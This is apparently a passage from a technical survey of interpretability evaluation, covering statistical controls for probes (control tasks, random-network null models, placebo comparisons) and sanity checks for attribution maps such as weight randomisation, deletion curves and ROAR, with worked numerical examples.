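Comparisons with random networks are older than control tasks. In 2018, Alexis Conneau and others reported that probes can recover information with high accuracy from randomised embeddings, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. In the same year, as Hewitt and Liang recount, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from networks with untrained layers as from trained ones. The trained networks gave clearly better accuracy only when the probe had less training data. Zhang and Bowman also had probes identify neighbouring words, and these probes did best on the untrained networks.

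A probe can predict tags from an untrained network's activations because different words still produce different activations, and with enough examples the probe can learn which activations go with which tag.

Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls. They passed ELMo's trained word vectors through a network with random weights and compared the result with ELMo's two trained layers. The figures below are for linear probes that predict parts of speech, and the control accuracies were calculated by subtraction.

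| Activations | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers over trained word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 2 has slightly lower accuracy than layer 1 and barely higher accuracy than random layers, but it has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that the probe relies less on word identity at layer 2 and more on information the network has computed from context.

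That inference is reasonable but indirect. Layer 2's selectivity is 10.8 points higher than the random layers', and 10.5 of those points come from a lower score on the control task. So the experiment mostly shows that word identity is harder to read at layer 2. A layer that lost some grammar along with a lot of word identity would also gain selectivity.

Probes on the random layers already reach 96% accuracy on parts of speech, so a trained network can improve on them by at most 4 points. On dependencies, the bilinear probe scored about 10 points higher on trained layer 1 than on the random layers, and about 5 points higher on trained layer 2.

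Researchers still use selectivity to compare networks at different stages of training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 properties through 19 saved copies from the training of two Pythia language models. Some of the properties were numbers, such as how probable a word is after the two before it. For these, the control task gives each sequence of three words a random value, and selectivity is the property probe's R² (the share of the variation its predictions account for) minus the control probe's R². Subtracting the control score matters because the ease of memorising words can also change during training, and that alone would raise or lower the raw score.

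### A p-value from random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time tested many places in the fish's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for an error in which an analysis produces an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

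Its remedy is to run the same analysis on B null models, such as copies of the network with new random weights. Let T_obs be the score for the trained network and T_b the score for null model b. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained network as one more draw, so p is never zero. The smallest possible p is about 0.01 with 100 random networks and 0.048 with 20, so 20 are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

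The paper claims that no "dead salmon" (false positives from random networks) can remain if the null models have entirely random weights. This is slightly too strong, because a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result for about one random network in 20, and for more if a researcher tests every layer without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The first of its three experiments used 1,000 sentences from film reviews on IMDb. A linear probe used BERT's average activation at each layer to predict whether a review was positive or negative. The probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its results were statistically indistinguishable from those on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

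BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A random network's activations still carry information about which words occur, and words like "awful" predict the label well. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. Since each activation in this version of BERT holds 768 numbers, 1,000 sentences is a small sample for training a probe, and a larger sample might have shown a clear difference between BERT and the random networks.

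The second experiment trained probes for parts of speech on 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only these layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is available from the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing a probe with always guessing the most common tag therefore credits the network with information that was already in its input.

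In the third experiment, the researchers fed place names to pythia-160m, a small language model, and trained probes on its activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude. The null models kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so much of the location information the probes found was present before any layer had processed the names. In the null models, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained network's R² at that layer was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random networks.

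A gap of 25 standard deviations can still be a small improvement if the random networks hardly differ from each other, and the paper describes the trained layers' advantage as slight. The comparison with random layers can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model eventually learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain, because a network that passed its embeddings on unchanged would keep an R² of 0.45 and beat the random layers' 0.38. To support that conclusion, the trained layers must also beat the embeddings, which is the kind of comparison conditional probing makes.

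### Four kinds of failure

The same paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong.

- Estimation error covers results that change with the random seed or the sample, such as the ranking of ELMo's two layers by accuracy, and results that appear only because nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a linear probe has to predict whether two numbers differ.
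- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher reports that a property is decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

Ordinary statistical methods handle estimation error, and null models catch many of the mismatches. Neither helps much with non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deepest problem.

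Its example is a tiny system that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if A or B is 1. The output could be explained as depending only on A or only on B. Both explanations predict the output correctly for every input, and both would easily outperform an explanation of a random system. A researcher can distinguish them only by intervening. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the explanation based only on B. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the one based only on A. An explanation consistent with both results must include both A and B.

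### What a null model keeps

The null models kept the trained embeddings in the place-name experiment but not in the sentiment experiment. This choice affects what a significant result means, so the paper recommends that researchers report it. The table lists the main options.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a better score for the original supports |
|---|---|---|
| Randomises all the network's weights | The architecture and, usually, word identity | Training made the property easier to read |
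| Randomises only the layers above the embeddings | The trained embeddings | Trained layers preserve or add more than random ones |
| Uses a copy from early in training | Whatever the network had learned by then | Later training made the property easier to read |
| Shuffles the labels of individual examples | The trained activations | The activations carry some information about the property |
| Gives each word a random label | The trained activations | The real labels are easier to predict than arbitrary facts about words |

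The emotion probe passed the test in the fourth row, but Bollepally and colleagues did not run the one in the first.

The paper also lists random rotation of the activations as a possible null model. A rotation changes every number in an activation, so it can test a claim about what a single unit represents. It isn't a useful test of an ordinary linear probe's accuracy, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score.

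### A smaller model as the comparison

A language model's activations just before it replies contain information about both the prompt and the upcoming reply, so a probe that predicts the reply may only be detecting what sort of prompt the model received. A random network is a weak control for this, because it may not represent features of the prompt that any trained model would.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used a smaller trained model instead. Llama-3.3-70B had answered 58 of 100 mildly awkward requests and asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each prompt to predict which response the model would give. With 8,192 numbers per activation and only 100 prompts, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance. He therefore scored the probes only on held-out prompts and repeated the whole procedure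 200 times with shuffled labels at every layer he tested.

At the best layer, the probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of reply) of 86.6%, compared with 50% for chance. From layer 16 onwards, it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. The same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had not written any of the replies, reached 72%. Ambiguous prompts tend to draw requests for clarification, and a small model also represents ambiguity.

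So the small model accounts for 22 of the roughly 37 points above chance. The remaining margin of over 14 points is better evidence that the larger model's activations contain something about its own reply. But as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges, the margin may also arise because the larger model represents the prompts in more detail. With 100 prompts, each accuracy has a sampling error of three to five points, so the margin is uncertain. A model of similar size that replies differently to the same prompts would be a better comparison.

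### When the control produces false positives

Every control score is an estimate, and subtracting a poor one can produce a spurious finding. *Excess Separability* (Braun, August 2026), a single-author preprint, shows this for probes that try to detect whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's test questions. The probe learns to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that are presumably absent from the model's training data. If it succeeds, the model may have been trained on the suspect questions, or the two sets may just differ as texts. On WikiMIA, a widely used test set that separates older from newer Wikipedia text, Braun's classifier reached about 86% without access to the model under test.

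An obvious correction is to subtract the accuracy of a control classifier that uses only features of the text. Braun tried this on simulated activations that had 96 numbers per layer and contained no memory of the suspect questions. The test statistic was the probe's largest margin over the control at any layer, and the test should have given a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Features in the control | Accuracy of the control | False positive rate |
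|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The number of questions was the same in each row. With more features and no more data, the control classifier does worse on new questions, so the probe's margin over it grows. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal the problem, because both classifiers then fall to about 50% and the gap between them disappears.

The emotion probe's 9-point margin over word counts could have the same problem, since a word-count classifier may need thousands of features. The similar margin over the input embeddings is safer, because that probe had as many features as the layer-11 probe.

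Braun's solution is to compare layers with each other. Let A_l be the probe's accuracy at layer l and C the control's accuracy. If the weights w_l add up to zero, then

Σ_l w_l (A_l − C) = Σ_l w_l A_l,

and the size of the control no longer matters. The false positive rate dropped to between 0 and 2.5%. But this comparison assumes that superficial differences between the two sets are equally easy to read at every depth. When Braun made them 50% easier to read towards the last layer, the false positive rate rose to 71.7%.

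He then estimated the effect of depth from the reference questions alone, by splitting them into two groups that differ in surface features and running the same analysis on them. Since the model has seen neither group, this placebo comparison should show only superficial differences. Subtracting its result brought the false positive rate back to 5%. The placebo has to use as many questions as the main comparison. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 21.7% when the placebo used half as many questions and 6.7% when it used the same number.

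The full procedure then failed on real models. Braun used language models with 1.4 billion parameters whose developers had deliberately put a random part of a benchmark's test file into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. The rest of the file served as the reference set, so the two sets differed only by chance. One of four tests gave p = 0.0075, which looked like a clear detection.

That test used questions that the model had seen 7 times. The same test on questions it had seen 50 times gave p = 0.21, although more repetition should leave a stronger trace. Braun found the cause by repeating the placebo split with eight random seeds. The placebo's result varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled-label scores that served as the null distribution. The original p-value did not account for this variation. When he added it to the null distribution, p rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and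 the detection was no longer significant.

The corrected value is approximate because the correction assumes that the placebo's errors are normally distributed and independent of the shuffled scores. The false positive rates in the table come from simulated data, so they may differ for real networks. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the details of the simulation, and it applies whenever a researcher subtracts another estimated score from a probe score.

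### Labels that the outputs fully explain

In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested a comparison of the same form as conditional probing in a setting where they knew the correct result was no gain.

One study examined image networks with routing signals, which control how the network processes an input, for example by selecting among several subnetworks. These signals often help a probe predict whether the network has classified an image correctly. Researchers have taken this as evidence that the routing signals contain information about errors that is missing from the network's outputs.

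To check that inference, Liang and colleagues used half of their images to fit a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of the network's confidence. On the other half, they kept the real confidence and routing signals but replaced the labels. An image with a fitted probability of 80% had an 80% chance of being labeled "correct", whether or not the network had classified it correctly. The new labels depend only on confidence, so routing can't add any information about them, even though its relationship with confidence is unchanged.

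A probe with one hidden layer still indicated a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests, while a linear probe indicated none. The linear probe had an advantage here because it could fit the curve behind the new labels exactly.

The false gains arose because the software kept the version of each probe with the highest accuracy on a validation set, while Liang and colleagues compared the probes by the quality of their probabilities. Predictions of 60% and 95% count the same toward accuracy. The baseline probe, which was given only confidence, reached its best accuracy after 18 passes through the data on average, when its probabilities were still poor. Its probabilities were best after 56 passes. For the probe that was also given routing, the two points were much closer, at 37 and 42 passes, so most of the apparent gain came from keeping an undertrained version of the baseline.

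When Liang and colleagues chose the version with the best probabilities from the same training runs, the false gains fell from 50 of 120 tests to none. In a second implementation, replacing the routing signals with random noise had the same effect as using them, with false gains in 80 of 120 tests under the accuracy rule and none when the version was chosen by its probabilities. Shuffling the routing signals among images, a common control, didn't prevent false gains either. Under the accuracy rule, they appeared in 308 of 1,920 comparisons with shuffled routing, which covered a wider set of output measures.

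The repaired comparison can miss small signals. Liang and colleagues planted one worth about 0.007 bits per image in the routing, and the comparison missed it in all 40 attempts. They also tried a test that first estimates which routing signals usually go with which outputs. It reassigns the signals among images in line with those estimates, retrains the probe on each of 79 reassignments, and computes a p-value with the same formula as for random networks. This test detected the planted signal in 21 of 40 attempts and gave false positives in only 59 of 3,840 tests where there was no signal.

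With the real labels, the test repeatedly found evidence that routing adds information in 12 of 176 combinations of network family, probe and output measure. None of the 12 passed a further check, which required the real routing signals to predict errors better than random noise did. Liang and colleagues note that routing can add information even in combinations that fail this check.

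## Testing attribution maps by randomising the network

Random networks can serve as a control for attribution maps as well as for probes. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some popular methods produce nearly the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

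### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test compares the trained network's map of an image with the map it produces after the researcher replaces some of its weights with random numbers. In the cascading version, the researcher randomises the layer nearest the output first and moves down until no trained weights are left. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights in all the others.

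For the label test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. The paper then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

One of their networks was Inception v3, which classifies ImageNet photographs and which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and ran the label test only on these. The methods included plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. Another was Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the last convolutional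 layer. (A convolutional layer applies the same small filters to every patch of the image.)

They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores, once with the signs and once with absolute values, and two measures made for images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two pictures and equals 1 if the pictures are identical. The other image measure compares the directions of edges. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero when they compared gradient maps with pure noise.

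| Method | Effect of random weights | Effect of shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signed correlation drops to zero almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still highlights most of the digit |

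Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed the weight test. Adebayo and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from one with completely random weights.

The mixed result for integrated gradients and gradient times input comes from multiplying by the input. Take four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying them by the random gradients (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4) gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4), and multiplying them by (−0.1, 0.4, −0.6, 0.3) gives (0, 0, −0.6, 0.3). The signs are reversed, but if the maps show only absolute values, both are blank on the first two pixels and bright on the last two, so a viewer will recognise the digit in both.

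### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no network, yet its output looks strikingly like guided backpropagation maps.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. Suppose each unit applies a filter w to an image patch y and outputs w·y if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The class score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by its unit's weight v. The gradient of the class score with respect to the patch is then the sum of v·w over the units with positive outputs. Guided backpropagation leaves out the units with a negative v.

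Let the patch be (1, 0) and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with v = 1 and once with v = −1, much as positive and negative weights balance in a large random network. Only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch. In the plain gradient, their positive and negative copies cancel to give (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive copies and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which has the same direction as the patch even though the filters are untrained.

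Nie and colleagues prove that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class the map is meant to explain. The plain gradient of the same network gives random noise. Guided backpropagation needs fewer filters to reproduce the image when the filters are small, because each covers only a small patch. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer image than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

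Training turns many first-layer filters into edge detectors. Patches without edges then get no response and drop out of the map, so guided backpropagation redraws mainly the edges of the image. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

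*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) showed that several related methods fail in a similar way. Common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor decomposition pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices turns almost any starting vector towards the same direction.

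For example, suppose every layer uses the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two classes start from the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Layers passed | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
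| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers, the two classes would have almost the same map. Sixt and colleagues observed this in two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For the affected methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Of the methods that modify the backpropagation rules, only DeepLIFT passed, because it lets positive and negative scores influence each other. PatternAttribution failed, although a closely related method passed both of Kindermans and colleagues' input-shift tests.

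Sixt and colleagues also confirmed that a bug in the original study's code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when the early layers were randomised. This fits an experiment by Nie and colleagues, who found that randomising only the first convolutional layer of VGG-16 blurred the map, while randomising the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. So guided backpropagation depends mostly on the learned weights in the early layers, which filter the image, and hardly on those that choose the class.

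### When a similar map is correct

A trained network and a random one can have similar maps because both maps correctly show what the network responds to. In an MNIST image, that can only be the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the weight test, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, because many show a single object in the centre.

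They designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that a random network responds to. In one task, each input was a pair of small photographs. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and bananas, the other from a group that included baboons and payphones, and the network had to name the object from the first group. After the network was trained to an accuracy of about 77%, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, whereas with a random network it highlighted both. In another task, the network was trained to recognise digits whose bottom half was missing. Its guided backpropagation maps of complete digits also differed from those of a random network.

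Yona and Greenfeld show these results as example images, without similarity scores. The paired photographs also suit guided backpropagation, because a baboon never determines the label. The early layers can therefore learn to stop responding to baboons, which, according to Nie's theory, would remove the baboons from the map. The experiment shows that failing the test on ordinary photographs doesn't prove that a method ignores the weights on every task. It doesn't show that guided backpropagation can identify which of two relevant objects supports a particular class.

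The label test has the same weakness. A network that has memorised a random label for every digit must still use the digit's pixels, because the rest of the image is black.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test may be too weak to help anyone choose a method, because guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass it when the task is suitable.

### Signs, scaling and noise

Whether integrated gradients passes the cascading test depends on how the maps are prepared, and it passes when the scores keep their signs. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) made this objection to an earlier workshop version of the study in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They also printed, below each map, the sum of its raw scores, which approximates the class score for the image minus the class score for a black image. The original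 study rescaled every map to the same range, which hides any change in that sum.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling loses this information, but reply that it doesn't affect how people perceive the pictures. Integrated gradients scores depend on the learned weights, but a person looking at the usual heat map may still be unable to tell a trained network from a random one.

Dividing each map by its largest absolute value also lets a single extreme pixel set the scale for the whole map. If that pixel doubles and nothing else changes, every other pixel's score appears to halve. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) divide by the root mean square instead.

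They also found a more serious fault in the similarity measures. For two matching windows A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)],

where μ is the average score in a window, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the scores are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. Noise therefore gets nearly the best possible result in a test that rewards dissimilar maps. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for squared differences.

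In the original study, Adebayo and colleagues used a comparison with pure noise to show that a high similarity score is meaningful. The same comparison shows that a method that returned fresh noise every time would pass the test perfectly. A gradient map may change a lot partly because gradients in deep networks are noisy, so a lower similarity score doesn't show that a method is better.

### Why the order of the layers matters

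Cascading randomisation leaves the early layers intact until the end. Until then, the network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the trained early layers and g for the later layers being randomised. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, the output doesn't depend on that pixel for any g, so an accurate map gives it a score of zero before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues conclude that faithful maps must stay somewhat similar to the original maps, and that a map could change further only by being less faithful.

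Large values in φ(x) also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose every value in one group is at least K times as large as every value in another, and the group of small values has r times as many members. When the large values make a positive total contribution to a unit in the next layer, the probability that the small ones contribute more is at most

1/2 − arctan(K/√r)/π.

For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. With 100 times as many small values, it rises to 25%. The bright regions of a map can therefore remain after randomisation even though the class score changes.

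In some networks, randomising a layer barely changes the output. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones. The attribution map also stayed almost the same, as it should when the output barely changes.

This work began because the weight-randomisation test conflicted with tests that blur the highest-scoring parts of an image and record how the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradient methods in the blurring tests. That isn't decisive evidence for these methods, because blurring removes edges, so the tests may favour maps that mark edges.

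The objection to the order of layers is much weaker when the whole network is random, because no trained φ remains. The input and the architecture, however, stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues show that even one random convolutional filter whose outputs are simply summed can produce maps that look like edge drawings.

### Which conclusions survive

None of these objections undermines the warning against judging maps by eye, because a single method that produces convincing maps for a random network is enough to justify it. The objections to randomising the network also don't affect the evidence that guided backpropagation cannot explain why a network chose one class over another, because Nie and Sixt tested this by changing the class while keeping the trained weights.

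The original claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the model at all was too strong. Integrated gradients fails the weight test on absolute scores and on visual inspection, but not on signed scores. Methods should not be ranked by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the weights, but they recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has an effect.

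### The weight test in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies address some of the objections. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) uses medical images, such as retinal scans, to test a vision transformer that produces its own attribution map as part of its computation. Randomising all the weights produced a map whose ranking of image patches was negatively correlated with the original's. The top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. But the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure of the test.

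Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. The vectors (5, 4) and (4, 5) from the earlier table have a cosine similarity of 0.976, although they rank their entries in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* therefore reports several measures, one of them with its chance level, and randomises the whole network instead of only the top. Its results can't rule out that noise contributed to the low overlap.

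*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to a weather forecasting network similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast. It repeats the randomisation with five seeds and reports the seed whose map is most similar to the original, which is the worst case for the attribution method. It also compares the trained network's map with the input itself, to check directly whether the map merely reproduces the weather data. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well, and the results were stable across 50 random forecast targets and the 50 with the largest errors.

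Other studies acknowledge the criticism but avoid only part of the problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because of Binder's work and compares absolute scores by rank correlation and edge directions. But Binder and colleagues advise against absolute scores, and their argument about noise also applies to rank correlation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16 and reports an SSIM of about 0.45 to 0.56. Since all the convolutional layers stay intact, a faithful map should keep some similarity, but nobody knows how much.

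*LAYER* (2025), a medical imaging study of low back pain, randomises the whole network and takes a significant drop in average attribution as confirmation that the attribution scores depend on learned weights. A lower average doesn't show that the scores moved to different tissue. An edge detector could pass the same check if its output were multiplied by the network's class score.

Averaging can reduce the influence of noise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a 2024 version of the test, by Hedström and others, that averages the results over noisy copies of each input.

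Even a clean pass on the weight test is limited evidence that a map explains a prediction. A program could add up all the weights in a network, use the sum to seed a random-number generator, and fill the map with its output. The map would depend on every weight and change completely when the weights changed, but it would contain no information about the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both of Adebayo's tests necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Integrated gradients passes the weight test with signed scores, but its scores did little better than guessing in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

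## Testing attribution maps by deleting parts of the input

A more direct way to check an attribution map is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and run the network again. If the class score falls sharply, the network seems to have relied on something in those pixels. But the researcher has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the network's response depends on the replacement.

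### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed two scores of this kind. For the deletion score, they set the highest-scoring pixels to zero, a few at a time, and plot the class probability against the share of pixels deleted. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell early. For the insertion score, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the original pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. They wanted tests that need no human annotation, because a network may rely on an object's surroundings.

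Suppose a network's class score for a four-pixel image is

f = 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0.1x₄,

where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the image is (0.5, 1, 1, 1). The class score is 1. Integrated gradients with a black reference gives the pixels 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the test deletes them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. With black as the fill, the class score goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the straight lines joining these points is

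(1/2 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0/2) / 4 = 0.375.

A random order lowers the class score by 0.25 per step on average, which gives an area of 0.5. The map therefore does better than chance, and no other order gives a smaller area.

### The fill value as a reference input

With mid-grey (0.5) as the reference, integrated gradients assigns the same four pixels attributions of 0, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The first pixel is already mid-grey, so its attribution is 0 and the test deletes it last. The table shows the area under the deletion curve for both maps and both fills.

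| Order of deletion | Black fill | Grey fill |
|---|---|---|
| Map with a black reference (1, 2, 3, 4) | 0.375 | 0.863 |
| Map with a grey reference (2, 3, 4, 1) | 0.525 | 0.788 |
| Random order, on average | 0.500 | 0.850 |

Deleting pixels in the order each map ranks them lowers the output faster than deleting them at random when the fill matches the map's reference, and more slowly when it doesn't. In a weighted sum, replacing pixel i with the fill value x′_i lowers the output by w_i(x_i − x′_i), which is exactly the integrated gradients score with x′ as the reference. The map that uses the fill as its reference therefore always scores best on the deletion test. In a deep network the match is less exact, because the effects of deleted pixels don't simply add up.

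Petsiuk's own attribution method, RISE, also uses the same fill as the deletion test. It dims random parts of the image to zero and scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masked images in which that pixel stays visible. On the network ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, ahead of LIME (0.122) and Grad-CAM (0.123). The shared fill can't fully explain this lead, because RISE also came first on the insertion test, which uses a blurred image instead of zeros.

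Petsiuk and colleagues had practical reasons for using two different fills. If they restored an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas, its sharp edges might lead the network to classify it as a balloon. Blurring avoids these edges, but it barely works for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

### Lost information or a damaged image

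The balloon is an example of a wider problem, often called missingness bias. Ordinary photographs don't have grey holes, so when a network trained on them gives a lower class score after a deletion, the cause may be the loss of relevant pixels or just the unfamiliar holes. Deleting words from text can cause the same problem. Removing "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but removing "film was" leaves "the not good", which is unlike most of a language model's training text.

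In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels was enough to identify most of the objects. Of the 76 points the original network lost, about 63 came from its unfamiliarity with the damage.

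The damage from deleting pixels can affect the ranking of attribution methods because it may differ from map to map. Some maps mark pixels scattered across the photograph for deletion and others mark one large piece, and a network may react very differently to the two.

### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution map for every training and test image and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images, repeating the training five times for each setting. A good map should lead to low accuracy, because replacing its highest-scoring pixels removes what a network needs to recognise the class.

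The experiments compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Two of the methods, random scores and an edge detector, ignore the network and served as controls. The table shows the accuracy after deleting 90% of the pixels.

| Pixels deleted first | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original photographs) | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
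| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| VarGrad on plain gradients | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The three basic methods did worse than random deletion on all three datasets. SmoothGrad did even worse on Birdsnap. When it was applied to plain gradients, deleting the 90% of pixels it scored highest left an accuracy of 65.0%, almost as high as on the original photographs. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did much better than random deletion. VarGrad takes the variance of a pixel's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, and SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those scores.

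The poor result comes partly from how the test treated signs. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed scores, so a pixel with a strongly negative score was deleted last, even though the network responds to it. When they squared the scores before ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than random deletion. ROAR therefore does not show that gradient maps contain no information about a network.

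### A retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't test the network that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the ROAR score as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

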